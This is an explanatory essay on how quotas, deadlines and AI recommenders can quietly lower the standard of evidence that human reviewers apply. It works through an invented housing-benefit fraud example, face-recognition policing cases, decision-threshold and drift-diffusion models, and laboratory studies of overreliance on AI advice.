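# How throughput pressure erodes decision thresholds in AI-assisted pipelines

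## Decision thresholds, quotas and AI recommendations

Police forces, armies, insurers, benefit offices and software companies all sort large numbers of cases into those they act on and those they leave alone. Many now hand the first sorting to an *AI recommender*, a system that scores, ranks or proposes cases for a person to approve or reject. An organisation's *decision threshold* is the amount of evidence it requires before it acts on a case. A low threshold catches more guilty, fraudulent or faulty cases, but also more innocent ones. *Throughput pressure* is demand for more outputs, or for more cases handled in the same time. Such pressure may lower the threshold without anyone deciding to lower it, and an AI recommender may make this easier because it can supply cases far faster than people can examine them.

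### One claim through the pipeline

An invented benefits office pays housing benefit on 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. The *base rate*, the share of all claims that are fraudulent, is therefore 2%. A model scores every claim from 0 to 100, and any claim that scores 80 or more goes to a human reviewer. Mrs Novak's claim scores 84. She changed banks twice last year, and a second adult is still on the electoral register at her address. That adult is the previous tenant, who moved out without telling anyone. Mrs Novak's claim is honest, but the office does not know that yet.

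The reviewer sees the score and the register entry. She can write to the landlord for the tenancy record, which takes a week and would clear Mrs Novak, or she can treat the register entry as enough. If she recommends stopping the payment, the office's rules require a letter giving Mrs Novak fourteen days to explain and a second official's signature before the money stops. Mrs Novak may appeal. She may also move in with her sister and never write to the office again, in which case the office closes the file as a prevented fraud.

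Stopping her payment would be a *false positive*, a case acted on that should not have been. *Precision* is the share of cases acted on that were correct, and it depends on the base rate. Suppose the model sends 300 claims to the reviewers, 150 fraudulent and 150 honest. Half its flags are wrong because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, even though it has found three-quarters of the fraud and wrongly flagged only about one honest claim in 65. If fraud were half as common, only about a third of the same model's flags would be correct, though it would be no worse at telling fraudulent claims from honest ones. People tend to overlook the effect of the base rate, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) warns that human biases of this kind can compound the AI's errors.

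The reviewers then cut the 300 down. How far they cut depends on what they ask to see:

| What reviewers accept | Payments stopped | Fraudulent | Honest | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenancy or bank record | 160 | 140 | 20 | 88% |
| The register entry alone | 240 | 148 | 92 | 62% |
| The extra cases only | 80 | 8 | 72 | 10% |

The last row gives the *marginal precision*, the share correct among the extra cases that a lower threshold lets in. The looser standard caught eight more frauds but left seventy-two more honest tenants without their benefit. A manager who looks only at the 62% may still find it tolerable.

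A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation shows *overreliance*, and the opposite fault is rejecting a correct one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls reliance appropriate only when people can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Someone who approves everything a very accurate system proposes will have a good record without checking anything. This habit is easier to see when the system is less accurate. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-generated advertisements with the help of AI judges that pointed out flaws. They accepted 75% of the findings about how the product looked, although only 46% of such findings matched the labels of people who had not seen them. If both figures applied to the same findings, the reviewers accepted at least 29 wrong ones in every hundred.

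### Three places for a threshold

The model's cutoff, 80 in the invented office, is the easiest threshold to see and to move. *LFR understanding the results* (2026), an Essex Police guide to cameras that compare passing faces with a watchlist, explains that a lower threshold identifies more people but raises the risk of false positives. Wilding and Boffey describe a dispute within the British police over such a cutoff in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The forces share a system that compares a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photographs. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that it suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher cutoff. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about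 getting fewer "investigative leads", and the following month the council reversed the order.

Those percentages count leads and do not measure how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. At the lower cutoff, four times as many searches produce faces that an officer must then judge, so a change at one stage adds work at the next. A cutoff can also become looser in effect while its number stays the same. If the benefits office's supplier retrains its model and scores run higher, a cutoff of 80 will admit claims that would have scored 70 the year before.

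The second threshold is how much evidence a reviewer wants before answering yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured it with word puzzles. They asked 290 people to judge whether a set of sixteen words contained a particular theme, some unaided and some with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. The analysis separated this threshold from people's ability to tell a true theme from a false one, which ordinary accuracy figures mix together. Participants who received a recommendation wanted less evidence than those who worked alone, and the estimated drop was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Participants who could explore the evidence but received no recommendation had about the same threshold as those who worked alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who received a recommendation without an explanation.

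Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a manager tracking only accuracy would have missed the change. Knowledge of the task made people better at telling true themes from false ones but had no effect on how much evidence they wanted. The participants were lay volunteers who did twenty puzzles each, and the size of the effect among professionals is an open question. The recommendation shifted how much evidence they wanted even though nobody had set them a quota.

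The third threshold is procedural, such as a letter, a second signature or a rule that a lead needs corroboration. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 of 23 American police departments with sufficiently detailed records had arrested people picked out by facial recognition without any independent evidence tying them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own written policy. The policy in St. Louis warned officers that the results were "nonscientific" and must not be the sole basis for a decision. Detectives there ran a blurred image of a partly masked man through the software, then steered a victim with a brain injury towards its candidate, Christopher Gatlin, in a photo line-up. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

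The St. Louis policy had not changed. Any of the three thresholds can fall this way while the other two and the rulebook stay the same.

### Quotas, caseloads and deadlines

An *output quota* is a required or expected number of positive results, such as targets, arrests or denials. Quotas push the threshold down because the quickest way to get more positives is to require less evidence for each. They can also make errors unavoidable. If the director of the benefits office asks for 240 stopped payments from a pile that contains 150 frauds, meeting the quota means stopping payments to at least 90 honest people, however careful the reviewers are. Sometimes people are expected to produce more positives without being given a number. The published documents show no stated target for the British forces that wanted their leads back.

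Demand for more cases per hour is different because it favours no particular answer. A hurried reviewer leans towards whichever decision takes less work. If stopping a payment requires a written memo and continuing it requires nothing, she is more likely to let Mrs Novak's payments continue. She is more likely to stop them if the AI's recommendation to do so arrives as a completed form and disagreeing requires a paragraph of justification. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, reach a similar result from a mathematical model of work waiting in line. In their model, every minute spent on one AI draft delays all the others when the queue is long, so a sensible reviewer raises the level of risk at which she checks a draft and spends less time on those she does check. AI output therefore passes on weaker evidence.

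Haste can also make reviewers worse at applying their standard, even when they haven't lowered it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists too short a viewing time among the things that stop overseers from noticing signs of trouble. A reviewer who has no time to notice that the register entry is three years old will approve more fraud and also stop more honest claims, and telling her to be stricter will not help.

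A deadline excludes evidence that is slow to arrive. The landlord needs a week to answer, so if the file must close on Friday, the reviewer decides without his answer. This may hurt Mrs Novak, depending on whether the office pays or stops payment when a file is unfinished.

### Rule change, drift and falsification

When more payments stop, the director may have signed a memo declaring the register entry sufficient. That may be a bad decision, but the memo shows who made it and when, and a claimant's lawyer can challenge it. The reversal of the British face-matching cutoff was a rule change of this kind, but the public learned of it more than a year later, and even then the Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to say which threshold was in force.

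*Threshold drift* is a gradual fall in the evidence accepted in practice, whether or not the written rule changes. For example, a reviewer skips the letter to the landlord one busy afternoon. Nothing bad follows, so she skips it again. Colleagues copy her, and new staff learn the job without it. A closely related idea in organisational theory is "practical drift", which Snook defined in *Friendly Fire* as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He used it to explain how two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. Two years of investigation had found no single culprit. Threshold drift is the narrower case in which a standard of evidence slips. The Post's findings on facial recognition fit this description only in part. They establish a gap between rule and practice, but they cover only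 one point in time, so they cannot show whether a department drifted from its rule or never followed it.

Falsified reporting is different from threshold drift. A reviewer might tick "tenancy record seen" when she has seen none, or the office might record a tenant who gave up her claim voluntarily as a detected fraud. The second example improves the figures without changing how anyone is treated, whereas drift changes how people are treated and can do so even when every entry in the file is true. Drift and falsification can also reinforce each other, and may have done so in both the American body count in Vietnam and CompStat, the New York police's system of management by crime figures.

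### Why the errors stay out of sight

Acting on a case often prevents anyone from seeing the evidence that would have shown the action to be wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through the standard example, bail. If a judge detains a defendant who seems likely to miss his court date, no one can observe whether he would have appeared. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, in which outcomes are recorded only for the people whom earlier decisions left free to produce them. Medical researchers have long known a version of it as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that if doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients, estimates of how accurate a diagnosis is can be wrong.

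Mrs Novak's case is less hopeless, because the landlord could settle it in one letter. But once her payment has stopped, nobody in the office has a reason to ask him, and the ledger already records the stopped payment as a success. Under a quota, the mistake counts towards the target. The British police documents have a similar gap. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the custody database, but, as Wilding and Boffey point out, nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a wrong match.

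Volume makes this worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors grow with the number of outputs. If one output in ten is wrong and review catches 80% of the errors, an office that produces 1,000 outputs catches 80 errors and misses 20. At 5,000 outputs, it catches 400 and misses 100. This example optimistically assumes that reviewers with five times the work don't tire and catch a smaller share of the errors.

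Missed cases are equally hard to count. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes a hypothetical conference where AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of those. These figures don't show what share of the acceptable papers was nominated, which could be anywhere from 13% to 100%. Estimating that share requires someone to read papers that weren't nominated, and an audit of 192 of the remaining 800 would give a fair estimate.

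### What would count as evidence of drift

Suppose the benefits office stopped 160 payments last year and 240 this year. The rise could be due to drift, more fraud, a better model that puts more real fraud in front of the reviewers, or a looser policy that the director chose and announced, and the counts alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

Precision, the obvious next measure to check, is less helpful than it appears. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows why with an example in which police search the car of any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. Suspicious drivers have a 75% chance in one group and a 50% chance in the other, so searches succeed 75% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, even though the threshold is the same. The success rate is an average over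 everyone above the threshold, and reveals little about the people who only just cleared it. Similarly, the office's precision could fall from one year to the next simply because fraudsters had learned to look more like honest tenants, even if its threshold stayed the same.

The ambiguity can even hide which group faces the lower threshold. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Every observable figure is the same in both situations, but the first group faces the lower threshold in one and the second group does in the other. According to *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017), police may search one group on less evidence even when success rates are equal. Both works use the threshold test, a statistical method that estimates thresholds and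 the distribution of risk together. It needs data from many departments and assumptions about how risk is distributed.

A more direct approach is to give this year's reviewers a sample of last year's files, with the old decisions hidden, and see whether they stop payments that their predecessors let run. Because the files are the same, neither more fraud nor a better model can explain a difference, and checking the dated rules would show whether an announced policy change could. The advertising study used a similar method with one reviewer, who marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the AI's findings on screen and, two weeks later, in 19% of scenes from the same advertisements with the findings hidden. This comparison covers only one person and tests the effect of the AI's advice, not of passing time. Some of the gap may also be real flaws that the reviewer would have missed unaided,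 but fewer than half of the findings held up, so such flaws are unlikely to explain all of it.

Files can also show what evidence reviewers had, for example by comparing how many stopped claims contain a tenancy record this year with how many did last year. This works only where somebody kept the records. Of the 40 police departments that gave The Washington Post their facial recognition cases, 17 had recorded too little to show whether officers had tried to corroborate a match. In November 2026 a New York City watchdog found gaps in record keeping, training and oversight in the city police's use of the technology, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

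The best check is an *independent measure*, a figure about the same events collected by someone who isn't judged on the output. In New York, a court-appointed monitor audits a sample of police street stops. Hoodline (2026) reports that police supervisors judged 99% of stops lawful in the first half of 2025, while the monitor judged 89% lawful. A gap like that shows that the supervisors' figure is too high. It would be evidence of drift if it widened from one audit to the next while the monitor's standard stayed the same. Attributing the drift to throughput pressure also requires comparing reviewers who handle similar files, some under the new target and some not.

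## Models of how quotas and haste move a threshold

When no quota applies, the evidence a decision-maker should ask for depends on what a correct action is worth and what a wrong one costs. Let B be the benefit of a correct action, C the cost of a wrong one, and p the probability that the case in hand is a true one. Acting brings an average benefit of pB and an average cost of (1 − p)C, so it beats leaving the case alone when

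p > C / (B + C)

If stopping an honest tenant's payment does nine times as much harm as stopping a fraudulent one does good, the benefits office should stop a payment only when it is more than 90% sure of fraud. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold falls to 50%.

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the original version by Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease treating and not treating have the same expected value. Their B is the benefit of treating a sick patient, and their C is the harm of treating a healthy one. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states the formula in terms of errors, dividing the harm of a false positive by the combined harm of a false positive and a missed case. These harms can also differ between records, so each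 record has its own threshold. The benefits office should require more evidence to stop rent payments for a family with no savings than for a tenant who could manage for a month.

### A reward for every output

Suppose now that every output earns the official a reward, λ, whether or not the output is correct. The reward may be money, credit towards promotion or merely an end to a manager's emails. The rule becomes

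p > (C − λ) / (B + C)

If B is 1 and C is 9, a reward of 1 lowers the threshold from 90% to 80%. A reward of 9 lowers it to zero, because the official then loses nothing by stopping anyone's payment.

The threshold depends on B and C as the official feels them, which may be far from the values a tenant would give. If a reviewer counts only the harm she hears about, and three out of four wronged tenants never complain, her C is 2.25 instead of 9, and her threshold is 69% before any reward. A reward of 1 then lowers it by 31 points, to 38%. The same reward lowers the threshold of a colleague who counts all the harm by only 10 points.

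Under a quota, the reward for each further output depends on the date and on how far the person is from the target. An official who is ten stops short on the last day of the month gains a great deal from each further stop, while one who has already met the target gains nothing. Thresholds should therefore fall as the deadline nears, fall most among people who are behind, and recover the day after. A flat bonus for each output would lower thresholds by the same amount all month.

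### Four cutoffs for 100,000 people

This model makes the benefits office example ten times larger, with 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are true cases. Each person gets a score. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1, and the mean is 0 for honest people and 2 for true cases. The office acts on everyone who scores above a cutoff, with no further review.

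| Cutoff | Outputs | True cases | False positives | Precision | Marginal precision of the added cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 449 | 317 | 132 | 71% | |
| 2.5 | 1,226 | 617 | 609 | 50% | 39% |
| 2 | 3,230 | 1,000 | 2,230 | 31% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 7,930 | 1,383 | 6,547 | 17% | 8% |

Moving from the strictest cutoff to the loosest multiplies outputs by nearly 18 but true cases by only a little over 4. Outputs grow faster because honest people far outnumber the others, and each step down the scale reaches a much denser part of their bell curve.

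The formula gives the reward needed to reach each cutoff in the table. Someone who scores exactly 3 has a 53% chance of being a true case, so 3 is the right cutoff for an office that considers the harm of a wrong action slightly greater than the benefit of a correct one. The chance falls to 29% at 2.5, 13% at 2 and 5% at 1.5. To lower the cutoff to 2.5, the reward for each output has to equal about 45% of the harm of a wrong action. A reward of 75% lowers it to 2, and 90% lowers it to 1.5. Raising the reward from zero to 45% adds fewer than 800 outputs, while raising it from 75% to 90% adds 4,700. Managers who raise targets in small steps may see little harm from the early steps and take this as a reason to go on.

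A fixed quota also gets harder to meet honestly as the office succeeds. Suppose it acts on 7,930 people in January, catches 1,383 true cases, and no new ones arise. That leaves 617 for February. If the quota stays at 7,930, at least 92% of February's outputs will be wrong, even if the officials make no avoidable mistakes.

### What a better model changes

The argument for an AI recommender is that it can separate true cases from the rest better than the old method did. If the mean score of true cases rises from 2 to 3 and everything else stays the same, a cutoff of 3 yields about 1,132 outputs at 88% precision. The office catches 1,000 true cases instead of 317, and its total output is two and a half times what it was, while the number of people it wrongly acts on stays at 132.

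An office that kept its old standard, acting whenever the chance of a true case exceeded 53%, would lower its score threshold a little further. With the better model, that standard corresponds to a score of about 2.83, which gives 1,358 outputs at 83% precision. Although the score threshold is lower than before, each action still meets the office's old standard of evidence.

The office could instead use the better model to produce more outputs. At a cutoff of 2.5, the model gives about 1,990 outputs at 69% precision, almost the same as the old model at its strictest cutoff, so a manager who monitors only precision would see hardly any change. But the office now acts wrongly on 609 people, up from 132, and some of the people it acts on have only a 29% chance of being a true case.

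If a quota exceeds the number of true cases, an office that meets it must act wrongly against some people, however good its model is. With 2,000 true cases and a quota of 7,930, at least 5,930 people face a wrong action, and precision cannot rise above about 25% unless the quota is lowered. The old model reached 17% at that volume and the better one reaches about 23%, so even a perfect model would add only about two points.

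### When scarce reviewers raise the cutoff

Pressure on staff can also make an organisation stricter about what it flags. If every flagged case takes up a reviewer's time, the office loses the value of that time, k, whether or not the flag is right. In the formula, k has the opposite sign to a reward, so the threshold rises to (C + k)/(B + C). An office with too few reviewers and no quota therefore has good reason to send them only the strongest cases.

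*Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) adjusts the cost-based threshold to fit the resources available. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) proves that when the limit on flags is binding, the best rule still ranks cases by how much better the evidence fits a true case than a false one, but the budget, rather than the base rate, determines the cutoff. In the example above, an office that would like to act at a cutoff of 2 but can handle only 1,226 cases has to raise the cutoff to 2.5. Precision improves from 31% to 50%, but 383 true cases go unflagged. This trade can be a bad one, because in many real problems, as *Adaptive Learning* points out, a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. Banks make the same trade when they cap the number of alerts their investigators receive.

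A shortage of staff may therefore have protected people unintentionally. When an AI recommender gathers the documents and drafts the decision, k falls and the threshold falls with it, even if no manager has mentioned a target. Some of this is progress, since strong cases no longer go unattended. It becomes a problem when officials felt so little of C that only k kept the threshold high.

### Haste as a reviewer between two bounds

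The formulas so far assume that the reviewer already has her evidence. A hurried reviewer also has to decide when to stop collecting it. Psychologists often represent this with the *drift diffusion model*, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two bounds, here "accept" and "reject". *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) writes the change in the evidence over a short time as

dX = v dt + σ dW

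where v, the drift, is the average rate at which evidence comes in, dW is random noise and σ is the size of that noise. According to *Knowing When to Move* (2026), which applies such models to people in traffic, the drift captures the quality of the information, the distance between the bounds captures caution, and the starting point captures a leaning towards one answer.

If the noise is 1, the probability that the reviewer ends at "accept" is

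(1 − e^(−2vs)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

where a is the distance between the bounds and s is the distance from "reject" to her starting point. Let v be 1 for proposals that are right and −1 for those that are wrong. A reviewer who works with an AI recommender probably leans towards approving its proposals, so let her start 60% of the way to "accept". Hurrying her halves the distance between the bounds from 2 to 1. A quota leaves the distance alone and moves her starting point to 80%.

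| Reviewer | Distance to "accept" | Distance to "reject" | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hurried nor under a quota | 0.8 | 1.2 | 93% | 19% |
| Hurried | 0.4 | 0.6 | 81% | 36% |
| Under a quota | 0.4 | 1.6 | 98% | 44% |
| Hurried and under a quota | 0.2 | 0.8 | 92% | 62% |

Haste alone makes decisions noisier, so the reviewer accepts more wrong proposals and rejects more right ones. A quota makes decisions looser, so she accepts more proposals of both kinds. An auditor who knows which proposals were right can tell the two pressures apart, because acceptance of right proposals falls under haste and rises under a quota. When both pressures apply, these effects nearly cancel. The reviewer in the last row accepts 92% of right proposals, almost exactly as many as her unhurried colleague, but she accepts more than three times as many wrong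 ones. Spot checks on whether right proposals are accepted would not detect this increase.

Noise does harm innocent people, though, because most flags are wrong when the base rate is low. This example assumes that these reviewers check the 3,230 people flagged at a cutoff of 2, and that what they find in the file is independent of the score. Unhurried reviewers with no quota accept 926 of the 1,000 correct flags and 417 of the 2,230 wrong ones. Hurried reviewers accept 808 correct flags and 810 wrong ones. Haste therefore raises the number of accepted flags by a fifth and cuts precision from 69% to 50%, even without a quota.

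In this model, halving the distance between the bounds cuts the average time per decision by about 70%, not counting the time it takes to open the file. Poor evidence produces the same errors but makes decisions slower. The acceptance rates depend on the drift multiplied by the distances to the bounds, so a reviewer who keeps her old bounds but has evidence half as informative also accepts 81% of right proposals and 36% of wrong ones. To tell haste from bad files, an office needs to know how long its reviewers spent as well as how often they were wrong.

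Psychologists developed the model for quick choices in which evidence flows steadily, whereas a landlord's letter may arrive all at once, a week late, or never. The percentages therefore show only the direction of the effect and are not a forecast for any real office.

### AI advice and the starting point

An AI recommendation may move the starting point. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes, for future measurement, a model in which effortless AI advice puts the user so close to one bound that very little evidence completes the decision, and well-designed obstacles push the starting point back to neutral. The word-puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller fits this model fairly well, since recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people wanted and had no significant effect on their ability to tell true themes from false ones. Participants who received recommendations also lowered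 their thresholds between the training and test phases, while those who worked alone or explored the evidence without a recommendation did not.

Accepting an AI's advice more readily sometimes improves accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who forms a view and then hears the AI's. The final answer is correct if both were right, if the person was right and rejected bad advice, or if the person was wrong and took good advice. Two reviewers can be equally good at telling good advice from bad but differ in how readily they accept it. Of the advice that contradicts their own views, the strict reviewer takes 50% of the good and 16% of the bad, while the lenient one takes 84% of the good and 50% of the bad. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time alone and the AI is right 90% of the time, leniency raises final accuracy from 82% to 89%. If each is right 80% of the time alone and the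 AI only 60%, leniency lowers it from 81% to 74%.

So whether leniency helps depends on how accurate the AI is on the cases at issue. When a quota applies, overall accuracy is a poor guide because the quota adds the recommender's weakest cases. In the table of cutoffs, 8% of the people added by the last step were true cases.

### Long queues

Cutting an inquiry short can be the best policy when other people are waiting. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) analyses a service that runs imperfect tests on one customer after another, as a triage nurse might. The best rule is to keep testing while the provider's belief about the customer stays within a certain interval, and to decide once it leaves. The interval's two bounds should move closer together as the queue grows. With a long enough queue, the provider should sometimes even give a diagnosis that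 contradicts the test results, which would never be right without congestion.

*Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested how people in the laboratory applied such rules, which include diagnosing on little or no information and stopping before a pending result arrives, and found biases. A benefits reviewer who closes Mrs Novak's file before the landlord replies is following the second rule, and on this account the reviewer may be acting sensibly.

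The argument for haste depends on what is in the queue. Patients in a waiting room are ill whether or not the hospital gets to them, so each minute spent on one delays care for the others. But an organisation chooses how long its queue of AI proposals is. Lowering the recommender's cutoff lengthens the queue, which then seems to justify a shorter look at each proposal. Bartolucci and Vivo's model of AI drafts waiting for review is a weak defence of haste for the same reason. The reviewer is right to hurry, given the queue, but someone else decided how many drafts to generate.

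### Measured and unmeasured work

A reviewer under a quota may also shift her attention toward the work that the quota counts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study an employee who divides limited attention between work the employer can measure and work it cannot. Pay tied to the measured work encourages effort but draws attention away from the rest. Their example is a factory where output is easy to count but quality is hard to measure, so piece rates lead workers to make more goods of worse quality.

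Their strongest example is a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to the homeowner without them. For a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to do up to a certain amount of work and does not mind how to divide it. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the contractor to put all of their effort into finishing on time, and the homeowner gets nothing of value. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even if the contractor is quite happy to bear financial risk.

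In the benefits office, credit for stopped payments could therefore end letters to landlords altogether, without a gradual decline. The reward λ makes the reviewer act on a lower probability with the same file, whereas here the file contains less evidence, and she may sincerely believe that she is as demanding as ever. An AI recommender sharpens the conflict between gathering evidence and producing decisions. An hour spent on the tenancy record means one fewer decision if each takes an hour to draft, but twelve fewer if the AI drafts them and each approval takes five minutes.

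The all-or-nothing result depends on strong assumptions, mainly that an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other and that the employee has no preference between them. Many reviewers care whether Mrs Novak is honest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general model also allows for tasks that support each other. If a reviewer has to read the tenancy record to write the letter that stops the payment, rewarding the letters may encourage the reading.

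They cite business evidence consistent with the theory. Makers of electronic components tended to use their own employees rather than outside agents on commission when individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of company-owned branches of the same chains typically get no explicit incentive. These patterns concern how firms pay people and are only indirect evidence about standards of proof. Still, the theory predicts that a quota in a pipeline should do the most damage where errors are hardest to detect, and less if somebody measures the quality of the decisions or if the person who checks them is not the one who earns the credit.

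### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The table of cutoffs shows how this can happen without anyone cheating. At the strictest cutoff, 71 of every 100 outputs are true cases. When the office aims for 7,930 outputs, only 17 of every 100 are, so a director who still reads the count as a measure of fraud prevented overestimates it by a factor of about four.

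Under Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, such use also corrupts the work that the figure was supposed to monitor. Campbell gave the example of an employment office that tried two measures of staff performance. When managers rated staff by cases handled, interviews became quick and ineffective. Staff rated by job placements concentrated on the easiest clients and neglected those who most needed help.

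The job placements suggest that officials can respond to quotas by choosing cases that are easy to process, whether or not they also accept weaker evidence. A simple threshold model leaves this out. In a benefits office, the easy cases would be tenants who do not open their letters or do not know how to appeal. The average quality of the evidence might hardly change while the burden shifted to the people least able to object.

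Neither law specifies how large the effect is or how quickly it happens, and Campbell admitted that the evidence for his was mostly anecdotal. The laws also don't distinguish honest distortion from falsification. They are useful as a warning that a target will change what the count means, but someone who wants to know whether a particular quota lowered a particular threshold has to look at decisions.

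### Migration towards the boundary

Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) explains how standards can slip even when there is no quota and nobody decides to lower them. He pictures daily work as movement inside a space with three edges. Past one edge the organisation goes bankrupt, past another the workload becomes unbearable, and past the third the work is no longer safe. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Management pushes them away from bankruptcy, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from overwork. Both pressures move the work towards the edge of safety.

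Rasmussen's example is the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different departments and firms made decisions about the ship's design, the berths, the cargo, passenger numbers and the timetable, each trying to save money or time in its own area. Nobody could see how the savings added up. Rasmussen argues that if the last mistake had not sunk the ship, some other ordinary variation in someone's work would probably have done so later.

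Overlapping safeguards can hide a shift in the threshold, because a breach of one has no visible effect and so nothing prompts people to restore it. Suppose a reviewer and a second signatory check proposals to stop people's payments, and each independently lets through 20% of the wrong ones. Together they let through 4%. If the reviewer gets busy and lets through 40%, the total is still only 8%, and she can tell herself that the signatory will catch the rest. If the signatory reasons the same way about her and also lets through 40%, the total reaches 16%. Four times as many innocent people then lose their payments, although each check lets through only twice as many wrong proposals as before.

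Rasmussen therefore expects drift wherever pressure for efficiency lasts and the boundary is hard to see. He expects safety campaigns to work only while management keeps them up, because the opposing pressure never stops. He also warns that people tend to use up an added safety margin by working closer to the new limit. An office would do this if it bought a more accurate recommender and then raised its targets. He thinks it more promising to make the boundary visible to the people who work near it and let them practise there.

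This account is easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Rasmussen also holds that workers almost never follow rules to the letter and that their departures are often sensible, so a skipped step alone does not show that an office is drifting towards harm. For a decision pipeline, the boundary has to be something an outsider can check, such as the marginal precision of the newest cases.

### How a lower standard becomes normal

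Rasmussen's pressures explain why a reviewer first skips the landlord's letter, and what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the *normalisation of deviance* explains why she later stops thinking of it as skipping. Vaughan developed the concept from the history of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose managers and engineers had come to accept damage to the booster seals because earlier flights had returned safely. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* describes the same process in health care. Staff report near misses, thin staffing or omitted procedures, but no patient comes to harm, and the poorer practice gradually becomes normal on the ward.

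Reviewers learn the same lesson from an apparent success whether it came from good judgement, luck or the silence of the people they wronged. Suppose a reviewer stops 20 payments without writing to the landlord, 18 of the tenants are honest, and only one wronged tenant in 50 wins an appeal. The chance that she hears of no successful appeal is about 70%. In that case she has been wrong nine times out of ten, but she would conclude from her experience so far that writing to the landlord is a waste of time. Her colleagues hear of no successful appeals either, so they have no reason to correct her.

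The accounts differ on what happens when the director scraps the quota. If the reviewer was responding to a reward, her threshold should recover at once, as the formula implies, and so should the time she spends on letters. Rasmussen's account gives less reason to expect a recovery, because the wish to save effort remains after the quota is gone. If the lower standard has become normal, it should persist without the quota, and new staff who never worked under one should apply it too.

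## Laboratory experiments on time pressure, rare targets and AI advice

Habits that people form under time pressure can outlast it, at least for a few minutes. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had 159 paid online participants prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, which pointed to one best medicine and sometimes to an acceptable but inferior one. The session had four five-minute blocks, and two timers appeared in every other block. One showed the time left in the block. The other allowed a minute per puzzle and then turned red, but participants could keep working.

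People who started without timers sped up when the timers appeared and stayed fast after they disappeared. Practice could explain part of this, but the team's second experiment suggests that the timers mattered more. In that experiment, 316 new participants worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without any. Those who received AI advice at the start of each puzzle and never saw a timer took 76 seconds per puzzle. In the first experiment, people with the same advice took 48 seconds in the blocks without timers, even though they didn't have longer sessions in which to practice. Reviewers may therefore keep their rushed habits after a rush ends, as Rasmussen's and Vaughan's accounts would predict, although a short puzzle game is weak evidence about long-term office work.

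### Advice before and after a first answer

Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the advice and could change their minds. A third group got no advice, and a fourth got a random mix of the three arrangements. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The best medicine earned full marks and an inferior one half marks. The researchers defined overreliance as the share of flawed recommendations, wrong or inferior, that participants followed. These are the averages from the second experiment, without timers and then with them:

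| AI advice | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | |
| Before the person's answer | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After the person's answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

When the advice came first, timers raised overreliance by 18 points (p = 0.008). When people answered first, the rise was smaller and less certain, and the slight fall in the mixed group was within the margin of error. In the first experiment, timers raised overreliance only from 51% to 56% when the advice came first, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The researchers think this rise was small because the timers had already changed how people behaved in the blocks without them. That is plausible, but only one of the two experiments found a statistically significant rise when the advice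 came first.

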